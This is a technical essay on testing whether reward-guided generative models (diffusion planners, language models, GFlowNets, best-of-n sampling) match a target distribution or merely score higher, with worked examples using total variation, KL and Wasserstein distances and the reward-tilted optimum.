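# Evaluating whether reward-guided generative models match a target distribution or only score higher

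## Generative models, rewards and target distributions

Reward guidance changes the outputs of a generative model, a program that produces text, images, molecules or plans for a robot, so that they score higher on a numerical measure called the reward. The usual evidence that guidance has worked is a rise in the average score. Developers and users often want more than this. They may want the model to produce what a skilled person would produce, as often as that person would, or to follow some other distribution that its designers chose in advance. This has to be tested separately, because a higher score does not show that the model matches the distribution.

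A generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs together with a way of drawing samples from it. Language models, for example, estimate a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or characters (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). Given the opening "The soup was", a model might assign "hot" a probability of 0.3 and "cold" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

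Generative models can also produce outputs other than text. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a generative model of robot behaviour. Each output is a complete plan, laid out as a two-row table with a column for each moment. The upper row holds the state of the robot and its surroundings, and the lower row holds the action to take. Sampling twice from the same starting state can give two different plans, such as one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right.

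Diffuser is a diffusion model, as are many image generators. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to real examples in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. Sampling starts from pure noise. At each step, the network computes a mean, and the sampler draws a slightly cleaner version from a bell curve around it. After some number of steps, often a few hundred, the output is a finished image or plan. The probability of a finished output is harder to compute than for a language model, because it is an integral over every path from noise to that output. Training instead uses a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability.

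### Where rewards come from

A reward is a function that takes a finished output and returns a number, with higher numbers for better outputs. Some rewards are programmed checks, such as the one in Janner and colleagues' block-stacking tasks, which returns 1 when a block lands successfully on the stack and 0 otherwise. Other rewards are learned from people's ratings or comparisons of outputs, which a second model is trained to predict. For language models, this second model is usually another language model, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes, and it is an imperfect proxy for people's preferences. Rewards can also come from a simulator, which runs a plan and adds up the rewards collected along the way into a total called the return.

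Simulated rewards are approximate too. In drug design, docking software estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between the docking programs Glide, which is accurate but slow, and AutoDock Vina, which is much faster but less accurate. The reward is usually a stand-in for what somebody wants, and a model can score higher by exploiting differences between the two.

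### Three ways to guide a model

The base model is the generative model before any reward is applied. The guided model is the result of applying a reward, whether during sampling, by selecting among finished outputs or through further training.

A diffusion model can take the reward into account while it samples. At each denoising step the sampler works out in which direction the reward rises fastest (its gradient) and shifts the mean of the step that way. The method goes back to classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used to steer an image model towards a chosen class of picture; the "reward" there was the log-probability that a classifier gave to the class. The new mean is

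mean + s × variance × gradient,

where s is the guidance scale. Suppose that one coordinate of a half-finished plan has mean 0.30 and variance 0.01, and that the reward rises by 5 per unit of that coordinate. A scale of 1 moves the mean to 0.35, which is half a standard deviation. A scale of 10 moves it to 0.80, five standard deviations away, where the base model's own step would almost never have landed.

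Large scales are nevertheless common, because small ones can fail. Dhariwal and Nichol found that at a scale of 1, their classifier gave the intended class a probability of about 50%, but the images did not look like that class. Scaling up the gradient raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the images look like the intended class. For a model trained without class labels, guidance at scale 10 made individual images more convincing but reduced how much of the range of real images they covered. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.61 to 0.76, while recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, fell from 0.63 to 0.44.

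Computing the gradient is complicated because the reward applies to finished outputs, while the sampler needs a direction at steps where the output is still mostly noise. In principle the right quantity is a value function, which predicts from a noisy intermediate state the reward that the finished output will earn. Janner and colleagues trained a separate network to make that prediction. Uehara and colleagues describe a shortcut that takes less computation, which is to score the model's current best guess at the finished output. Either prediction can be wrong. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason, which is that a predictor trained on the base model's samples has to judge, during guidance, kinds of samples that the base model seldom produces. The paper's remedy is to repeatedly collect new samples under guidance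 and retrain the predictor on them.

A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no gradients or access to the model's internals. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a base model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The worse output is selected only if all n draws produce it, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/2ⁿ. With four draws, the better output is selected 15 times in 16. However, selection can only return outputs that the base model produces. If the best output has a probability of one in a million, n must be around a million before that output is likely to appear.

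Both of these methods leave the base model's parameters alone. Reinforcement learning changes them: the model produces outputs, the reward scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. If the objective is the average reward and nothing else, the best possible model produces only the output with the highest reward (or several, if they tie). Oertell and colleagues review work that trained diffusion models for reward in this unrestrained way, and report that it can lead to overfitting of the reward and to mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on a few of the outputs it ought to produce. The common safeguard is a penalty for leaving the base model. Training then maximises

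average reward − β × (divergence of the guided model from the base model),

where β sets the weight of the penalty and the divergence is the KL divergence, defined below. A small β lets the reward dominate. The notation varies: Uehara and colleagues write α for this weight, while Oertell and colleagues use η for its inverse.

A large guidance scale corresponds to a small β, because when Uehara and colleagues derive gradient guidance from the penalised objective, the gradient of the value function is divided by the penalty weight β. Guidance can also be combined with reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) mixes the outputs of a base model and its reinforcement-trained version during sampling, and derives that changing the mixing scale is equivalent to changing the penalty weight without retraining.

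### Two kinds of target

The target distribution is the one a guided model should reproduce, and it has to be specified before anyone can say whether the model matches it. Often the target is the behaviour of an expert, who may be a person, a group or a stronger model. The expert distribution is how often that expert produces each output. Usually nobody can write this distribution down, so it can only be sampled. For block stacking, Janner and colleagues trained on 10,000 demonstrations from PDDLStream, an automated planner. Even a collection of that size has few or no examples of rare plans. A plan that the expert produces once in 10,000 attempts has a 37% chance of being absent from it.

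Other targets have a formula. The exact optimum of the penalised objective above is the reward-tilted distribution, in which the probability of each output is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). Computing the constant of proportionality would mean summing that product over every possible output, which is infeasible for texts of ordinary length, but the ratio of two outputs' probabilities can be computed without it. If two outputs have the same base probability, β is 1 and one reward is a point higher, the target produces the higher-reward output about 2.7 times as often.

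The possible tests depend on whether the target is given by a formula or only by samples. With a formula, an evaluator can check whether the guided model's probabilities are in the right ratios, at least when those probabilities can be computed. With only samples, the evaluator has to compare them with the model's outputs, for example by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

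Suppose an expert steers a robot left around an obstacle in half of all runs and right in the other half, while a guided model steers it left in 90% of runs. Three standard quantities measure the difference between these two distributions.

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here the probabilities of left and right each differ by 0.4, so TV is 0.4. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event, so here the probability of any event in a single run differs by at most 40 percentage points.

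The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and it matters which distribution does the averaging. Forward KL, written KL(target‖model), averages log(target/model) over the outputs of the target:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Reverse KL, written KL(model‖target), averages log(model/target) over the outputs of the model:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

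Forward and reverse KL move further apart as the model becomes more extreme. If the model goes left 99% of the time, forward KL rises to 1.61 and reverse KL only to 0.64. If it never goes right, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only 0.69. Forward KL therefore penalizes a model for missing outputs that the target produces. If the roles are swapped, so that the expert goes left 99% of the time and the model splits its runs evenly, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61, because reverse KL penalizes outputs that the target rarely produces. TV is 0.49 in both 99% cases, so it doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

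The penalty in reinforcement learning is also a KL divergence, KL(guided‖base), but it measures distance from the base model, not from an expert. If the base model has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 1 and 0, leaving it unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always producing the better output gives a reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.69. With a penalty weight β of 1, this scores 0.31 after the penalty, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. With β at 0.1, it scores 0.93, which is much better, but neither score shows what an expert would do.

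Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model is at most log(n) − (n−1)/n, which many papers had given as the exact value. For n = 100 the formula gives about 3.6, but in Beirami and colleagues' two-output example the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69. The formula is accurate when every output is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to repeat one, a condition that the papers using it had not stated.

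Average scores do not measure any of these distances. In three simulated mazes Diffuser scored 113.9, 121.5 and 123.0, and Janner and colleagues took scores above 100 to mean that it outperformed a reference expert. Diffuser made these plans by fixing the start and the goal and filling in the rest, without a reward gradient. The mazes give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the scores are good evidence about whether Diffuser reached the goal, but almost none about whether it chose the same corridors as the expert. The same difficulty arises for every guidance method described above, because a higher average score after guidance does not show whether the samples match the target distribution.

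## Four claims from higher reward to a matched distribution

Someone who reports that guidance worked may be claiming any of four things. Reward improvement means the guided model has a higher average reward than the base model. Mean-reward parity means its average reward equals the target's. A reward-distribution match means the guided model's outputs receive each reward as often as the target's do. A full match means the guided model and the target give every output the same probability.

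The differences are easiest to see in a model with only four possible outputs. A and B have a reward of 1, C has 0.5 and D has 0. The target is an expert who produces A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. The table compares this expert with a base model and four models that guidance might produce.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | TV from the expert | Strongest claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
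| Expert | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | (target) |
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 | none |
| Mild guidance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | reward improvement |
| A or D | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | mean-reward parity |
| A or C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | reward-distribution match |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | reward improvement |

A full match implies a reward-distribution match, because the probability of earning a given reward is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that earn it. The expert earns 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and so does any model that gives A and B the expert's probabilities. A reward-distribution match implies parity, because the average depends only on how often each reward occurs. Here the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Parity implies an improvement over the base model only if the target scores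 better than the base model, as it does here. For example, perfectly imitating an expert who averaged 0.3 would lower this base model's score.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Mild guidance raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.75, which is still below the expert's. The A-or-D model matches the expert's average of 0.9 exactly, but a tenth of its outputs get zero reward, while the expert's never get less than 0.5. Its TV from the expert is 0.6, the same as the base model's. The A-or-C model gets each reward as often as the expert does, but it never produces B, which makes up 40% of the expert's output.

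A model that satisfies a stronger claim can also be further from the target than one that satisfies only a weaker claim. The mildly guided model fails parity and has a TV of 0.2, while the A-or-C model matches the target's reward distribution and has a TV of 0.4. The claims are ordered by implication, so their order does not show which of two models is closer to the target when neither fully matches it.

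### When two of the claims coincide

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, parity and a reward-distribution match are the same, because the average is the share of successes. If every output has a different reward, a reward-distribution match is a full match. Learned rewards often come close to this, since a network that returns decimal numbers seldom gives two outputs exactly the same score.

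This is less useful than it sounds. Suppose B's reward were 0.999. The A-or-C model would get a reward of exactly 1 on 80% of its outputs and the expert on only 40%, so the two reward distributions would have a TV of 0.4. A histogram of the rewards would hardly show the difference. Neither would the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, or roughly the average distance that rewards have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 40% of the probability moves by 0.001, so the distance is 0.0004.

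Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, chose the Wasserstein distance because total variation (TV) distance can require too much data. They proved that in some decision problems, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the TV distance between return distributions below about 0.18 grows exponentially with the number of steps. They are interested in risk. Two investors can have the same average return even if one occasionally loses everything, so an imitator that matches only the average may copy the wrong investor.

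They also showed that if the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes differ by at most ε/α. The A-or-D model's rewards are 0.1 from the expert's by this measure. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, the expert averages 0.5 and the model averages 0. This difference is within the bound of 0.1/0.1 = 1, but it can't be seen in the overall mean.

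### The reward gap and total variation distance

When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap in mean reward between two distributions is at most their TV. To prove this, write the gap between a model and its target as

Σ reward(x) × [model(x) − target(x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs x. Divide the outputs into those that the model produces too often and those that it produces too rarely. The excess probabilities add up to the TV, and so do the shortfalls, because the model's and the target's probabilities both sum to 1. Since no reward is below 0 or above 1, the outputs in excess contribute something between 0 and TV to the sum, and the outputs in shortfall contribute something between −TV and 0. The total therefore lies between −TV and TV. If the rewards span a range of width w instead, the bound is w × TV.

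For the base model in the table, the shortfalls are 0.3 each on A and B, and the excesses are 0.1 on C and 0.5 on D. The mean falls short by 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, just under the TV of 0.6. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, states the bound with an extra factor of 2, but the argument above works without that factor.

A gap in mean reward can therefore refute a match. The model that always produces A beats the expert's average by 0.1, so its TV from the expert is at least 0.1. The true TV is 0.6, but that can't be determined from the averages alone. In practice, both averages come from samples, so the gap has to exceed the sampling error. The expert's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an average over 100 of them a standard error of 0.02, so a gap of 0.1 would be hard to explain by chance.

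*On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests guidance on robot planning, using flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. In a simulated task called Hopper, some guided planners scored as high as 113.3 on a scale where 100 is the expert's score. Unless sampling error explains the extra 13 points, these planners do not match that expert. The guidance targeted the reward-tilted distribution rather than the expert's, so this mismatch is not a fault in the guidance.

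Feng and colleagues had better evidence about that target than the scores. They compared the spread of predicted returns with the ideal spread, and on two-dimensional synthetic data they measured the Wasserstein distance between the guided outputs and the target. One of their methods estimates the guidance by averaging over samples, and its outputs moved closer to the target as the number of samples rose from 5 to 10,000. But it was poor at restoring degraded pictures of faces, a task for which it would need an infeasible number of samples. Its success in two dimensions is therefore weak evidence that it reaches the target for larger outputs.

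### Parity offered as evidence of a match

Researchers working on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) have disagreed about what they can conclude from an average. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule piece by piece, and it is trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. The expert in the table is a target of this kind because the rewards 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 sum to 2.5, and dividing each by 2.5 gives the expert's probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

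Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, designed tasks in which they could list every possible object and so compute the target's true average reward. One task was to generate DNA strings of ten letters, rewarded for how strongly they bind to a yeast protein. A standard GFlowNet converged to 78.3% of the target's average, and the best variant reached 80.2%. The shortfall is far larger than the variation between runs, so these models did not match the target. In other tasks the models reached 100%, which establishes only parity. As Shen and colleagues point out, the averages can agree while the model gives every object the wrong probability. This happens in the four-output example with the probabilities 0.5, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05.

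They still had some reason to report the average. In their experiments, the error in the mean reward closely tracked the result of a test on the whole reward distribution. The simpler measure may have worked because the models mostly erred in one direction, producing low-reward objects too often. The two measures could disagree for a model that had learned to favour a few high-reward objects.

*Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) went further. It defined accuracy as the model's average reward divided by the target's, capped at 100%, and concluded from the results that its method "matches the target distribution in most cases". On this measure, the A-or-D model and the model that always produces A both have perfect accuracy. The cap makes the problem worse by hiding averages above the target's, which would show that the distributions don't match.

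*Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) objected to an earlier practice of always treating a higher average reward as better, because a model that has collapsed onto the highest-reward outputs also has a high average. The paper recommended measuring how far the model's average reward is from the target's, alongside other measures of sampling accuracy. This difference exposes the model that always produces A, but it is zero for the model that produces A or D.

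Reporting a separate number for each claim is clearer. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) estimated the TV from the target on three benchmark distributions, and on other tasks recorded the average log-reward of the best 200 distinct objects found. The best-200 average measures success at searching and would not fall if the model also produced thousands of low-reward objects, so it does not even show that the model's average reward improved.

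### From one reward to every reward

A model that matches the expert's average reward under every possible reward function must also match its distribution, but matching under one reward function is not enough. Ciosek restates the standard result that if two distributions have average rewards within ε of each other for every reward function between 0 and 1, their TV is at most ε. The proof uses the reward function that gives the largest gap, which assigns 1 to each output that the expert produces more often than the model and 0 to the rest. For the A-or-D model, this function assigns 1 to B and C. The expert's average reward is then 0.6 and the model's is 0, so the gap equals the TV.

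The result matters for imitation learning, in which a model learns from an expert's demonstrations and usually nobody knows the expert's own reward. It does not follow that a single well-chosen reward can produce a match. Ciosek studied training with a reward of 1 for every action that appears in the expert's demonstrations and 0 for every other action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then under mild conditions and with enough demonstrations, maximising this reward brings the learner close to the expert in TV. If the expert's choices vary, the method fails, because some policy without any randomness always attains the maximum. In the four-output example, the demonstrations would contain A, B and C, and always producing A would earn the full reward. (A penalty for leaving the base model changes the optimum, which can then keep some randomness.)

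"Every reward" must also include rewards that depend on the output as a whole. Suppose that an expert steers a robot past two obstacles, always passing one on the left and the other on the right, in random order. A model that picks a side independently at random for each obstacle also goes left half of the time at each. Any reward that adds up separate scores for the two choices therefore has the same average for the model and the expert. Yet half of the model's plans pass both obstacles on the same side, which the expert never does, and the TV between the two distributions of plans is 0.5. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that matching how often the expert takes each action in each state captures short-term behaviour but can miss long-term behaviour.

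In this example, the expert and the model differ in the spread of their returns. If each pass on the left earns a point, the expert's total is always 1, while the model's total is 0 or 2 half of the time. A policy that chooses each action from the current state and time alone can always match the expert's average return, but Lazzati and Metelli proved that in one three-step problem, every such policy's return distribution stays at a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.5 from the expert's. Matching the expert's distribution there requires a policy that also uses what happened earlier.

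### Experts who err and experts who differ

A model that fully matches a fallible expert also reproduces the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert now produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of 0.8. A model that replaces every D with B has an average of 0.9 and a TV of 0.1 from this expert. This is the smallest TV possible for that gain because, by the bound above, a model that beats an expert's average by some amount must have a TV of at least that amount from the expert.

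Whether this counts as failure depends on the claim. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as successful if its average reward is no more than ε below the demonstrator's, with no penalty for exceeding it. This is a one-sided version of parity, and the model that always produces A passes it. The number of demonstrations needed for the paper's guarantee grows in proportion to 1/ε when the demonstrator is always right, and up to 1/ε² when the demonstrator errs.

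When several experts make different mistakes, a model trained on all of them can outperform each one. For example, three chess players might each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise play a bad move that the other two never play. In their pooled moves, the best move has probability 0.6 and each bad move about 0.13. Low-temperature sampling raises all the probabilities to a power greater than 1 and renormalises them, which favours moves that were already common. Squaring raises the best move's probability to 0.87. If the best move earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward rises by 0.27, and the total variation distance from the pooled distribution is also 0.27.

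*Transcendence* (2024) reports that chess models sampled in this way surpassed the players who produced their training data. The paper attributes the gain to removing errors and presents no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Such models play better than the experts they learned from because they do not match the experts' distribution of moves.

Experts can also differ without anyone being wrong. If one expert always produces A and another always produces B, a model that produces each half of the time matches an equal mixture of the two but has a TV of 0.5 from either person. If the first expert contributed 80% of the demonstrations, matching the data means producing A 80% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to specify whether the target is one person, an equal mixture or the data as collected. The result also depends on how many outputs are compared at once. Ten outputs in a row from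 either expert are all the same, but ten independent outputs from the half-and-half model are all the same only about once in 500 attempts.

### One right answer or many

Reward and match nearly coincide when a question has one right answer. If the expert is always right and a model is right 97% of the time, the reward gap and the TV are both 0.03. If both make mistakes, their mistakes may differ, but when each is right at least 95% of the time, their TV is at most 0.05. High accuracy is then good evidence of a close match, although it doesn't show whether the rare errors are alike.

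This evidence disappears when questions have several right answers. Joshi and colleagues count the models that score perfectly, and there are many even if each model must choose one or more right answers to each question and pick evenly among them. A question with k right answers allows 2ᵏ − 1 such choices, which is one choice for a single right answer and three for two. Ten questions with two right answers each therefore allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different models with perfect scores, and at most one of them matches a given expert.

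When the output is the full text of a solution, most questions that appear to have one right answer have many. Joshi and colleagues give the example of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, whose correct solutions vary in approach, wording, spacing and punctuation. A model may match the expert's final answers exactly while its solution texts have almost no overlap with the expert's. Joshi and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for most question-answering systems, which need to produce only one correct solution.

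### Matching on each prompt or on average

A language model usually responds to a prompt, the question or opening text that a user supplies, and each prompt has its own distribution of outputs. Suppose that two prompts are equally common. The expert always answers the first with A and the second with B, while the model does the reverse. Across both prompts, the expert and the model each produce A half the time and B half the time, so the pooled outputs match perfectly, but the TV on each prompt is 1.

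Average reward can hide the same failure. If an expert averages 1 on one prompt and 0.8 on another, and a model averages 0.8 on the first and 1 on the second, both have an overall average of 0.9. Joshi and colleagues define a model's value as its average reward over prompts, so this model would be at parity with the expert in their sense.

Comparing pairs of prompt and output solves this problem. If the expert and the model receive the same prompts with the same frequencies, the TV between their pairs equals the TV on each prompt, averaged over prompts. In the reversed example this is 1, because the expert and the model have no pair in common. The average can still be low when the model fails badly on rare prompts. A model that matches the expert perfectly on 99% of prompts but shares no output with it on the remaining 1% has an average TV of only 0.01.

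Matching an expert's distribution on every prompt may be impossible to learn from demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues consider infinitely many questions for which every answer is correct. A model can earn the full reward without any demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations guarantees that it will match a particular expert. The expert's habits on one question need not resemble those on the next, so the demonstrations do not show what the expert would do on questions they do not cover. Real experts tend to be more regular than this. If the expert belongs to a limited class that the designers have specified in advance, ordinary training on demonstrations approaches the expert's distribution. This requires assumptions about how the expert chooses among good answers, which are not needed to match only the expert's reward.

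## The distribution that a reward implies

Training for a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, targets the reward-tilted distribution, whether or not anyone chose that target. Some experts' distributions have this form, but many do not.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

The penalised objective for a model p is

J(p) = average of r(x) under p − β × KL(p‖base).

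Define the tilted distribution as

p*(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log(p*(x)/base(x)) + β log Z.

Now substitute this expression for the reward in J. The penalty is the average under p of β log(p(x)/base(x)), so the base probabilities cancel, leaving

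J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p‖p*).

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p* are identical. So p* alone maximises the penalised reward, and any other model falls short by β times its reverse KL from p*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore a form of distribution matching. The derivation does not depend on the data being text, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target for generators of images, text and protein structures.

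In the four-output example, the base model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and their rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. With β = 0.25, the factors exp(r/β) are 54.6, 54.6, 7.39 and 1. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 5.46, 5.46, 2.22 and 0.5, which sum to Z = 13.64. Dividing by Z gives the middle row of this table.

| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | TV from the expert |
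|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.322 | 0.325 | 0.514 | 0.447 |
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.882 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.190 |

The expert produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Setting β to 0.25 brings the tilted distribution about as close to the expert's as any β can, because a larger β leaves too much D and a smaller one removes too much C. As β falls, the mean reward keeps rising, but the distance from the expert falls and then rises.

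At β = 0.25, the highest possible value of J is β log Z = 0.653, and the expert scores 0.643. The model that produces A 80% of the time and C 20% has the same distribution of rewards as the expert, but it scores 0.504 because it is further from the base model. The penalised score can therefore distinguish two models that the reward alone cannot, but the penalty measures distance from the base model, not from the expert.

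### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the term distribution collapse for what happens when training maximises the reward with no penalty. They stress that neither more thorough exploration nor a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly would prevent it, because the unpenalised optimum would still produce the same best text every time.

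They argue that with the penalty, training becomes Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution using evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Their proof uses rewards that are never positive, so that exp(r) can serve as the probability that an output counts as optimal. This restriction is harmless whenever rewards have a maximum, because subtracting that maximum from every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

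In the example, subtracting 1 from each reward, dividing by β = 0.25 and exponentiating gives the probability that each output counts as optimal, which is 1 for A and B, 0.135 for C and 0.018 for D. If a program draws outputs from the base model and keeps each with this probability, it keeps about a quarter of them, and the kept outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering of this general kind and penalised training as two ways of approximating a posterior.

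In this account, however, nobody observes the evidence, and the designer decides how strong it is. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 has the same effect as counting the evidence four times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing such settings and doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

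The 2022 paper describes the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. In his thesis, Korbak later changed this to the assumption that the model optimally trades off reward against fit to the prior. The new wording is more accurate, but it builds the penalty into the evidence, so Bayes' rule gives less of an independent reason for the penalty. The algebra above holds under either wording.

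Korbak and colleagues also argue that training with a divergence penalty succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises a reward. They base this on two comparisons. Reward maximisation without the penalty degrades the model, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL to a target and is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of penalised training.

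This assumes that the user wants a distribution. A system that has to act may do best by choosing the best action every time, and a designer who wants variety could reward variety directly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that methods that use the whole distribution often beat taking the most probable output.

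### What "reward training matches a target" assumes

The identity for J supports the claim that reward training matches a target only if training includes the KL penalty with a known β, training reaches the optimum, and the tilted distribution is the intended target.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers do not always include the penalty. They still consider the tilt a reasonable model of the result, since training starts at the base model and usually stops before it has moved far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that stopping early often works about as well in practice as an explicit penalty, but that the formal Bayesian result probably does not carry over. This doubt is justified, because a model can stay near the base without being a tilt of it. For example, if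 A and B have equal reward, shifting a little probability from A to B leaves the average reward unchanged and the KL small, but no tilt by this reward would make that shift.

The target also depends on the direction of the KL penalty, so knowing only that training used "a KL penalty" isn't enough to determine it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the optimum when the penalty is KL(base‖p) instead of KL(p‖base). It is β × base(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the four-output example with β = 0.25, this target gives D a probability of 0.117, about three times as much as the usual tilt does. They also mention evidence that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, may have estimated the KL(base‖p) penalty by accident.

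Whether trained models reach the optimum must be measured, but the identity relates any shortfall in their penalised score to their divergence from the target. A model whose penalised score is 0.01 below the maximum has a reverse KL of 0.01/β from the target, which is 0.04 when β is 0.25 and 10 when β is 0.001. With a weak penalty, a model can therefore score very close to the maximum and still have a very different distribution from the target.

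### Which experts are tilts of the base model

Suppose that training does reach the tilt. It matches an expert only if the expert's distribution is itself a tilt of the base model by this reward. Setting p* equal to the expert in the definition and taking logarithms gives the condition

log(expert(x)/base(x)) = r(x)/β − log Z.

The log-ratio of expert to base, plotted against the reward, must be a straight line with slope 1/β. The expert in the example narrowly fails this test. Its log-ratio is 1.39 for A and B, −0.41 for C, and minus infinity for D, which it never produces. A tilt with finite rewards gives some probability to everything the base model produces, including D.

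A designer who can change the reward can fix this. With β still at 0.25, raising C's reward from 0.5 to 0.552 and lowering D's from 0 to −1 brings the TV distance from the expert below 0.001. This works because A and B, which have the same reward, also have the same log-ratio. Rescaling the reward can straighten any curve of log-ratio against reward, but two outputs that started with the same reward will still have the same reward afterward.

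Now suppose that the expert produces A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. The distribution of rewards is the same as before, so the average is still 0.9. But the tilt gives A and B equal probabilities at every β, because they have equal rewards and equal base probabilities. The distances from any shared probability to 0.7 and 0.1 add up to at least 0.6, so the TV is at least 0.3 for every β and every rescaling of the reward.

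Tilting can therefore reproduce the expert distribution only if the log-ratio of expert to base is a function of the reward. This means that outputs with the same reward must have the same relative probabilities under the expert as under the base model. If they do, a tilt that matches the expert's reward distribution also matches its full distribution; otherwise, tilting can match the reward distribution at best.

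Learned rewards seldom tie, which makes the condition easier to satisfy formally. If B's reward were 0.999, a β of about 0.0005 would make A seven times as likely as B, as the second expert requires. But a β that small also turns ordinary reward differences into extreme probability ratios, so C, whose reward is 0.5 lower, would get almost no probability, and the TV would be 0.2.

If the base model can produce every output that an expert produces, a reward equal to β times the log-ratio of the expert's probability to the base model's implies the expert's distribution. This reward has to be learned from examples of the expert's outputs, and it measures how typical an output is of the expert rather than how good it is.

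### The distribution of best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling has no β, but its distribution also has a formula. Arrange all outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. A draw from the base model is then a random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the rightmost of n points. All n points lie to the left of position t with probability tⁿ. Beirami and colleagues use this argument to show that best-of-n produces x with probability

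F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ,

where F(x) is the base model's probability of a reward no higher than r(x), and F⁻(x) is its probability of a strictly lower one. Their result assumes that no two outputs have the same reward. If some do, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group, and choosing at random among tied draws divides that total in the base model's proportions.

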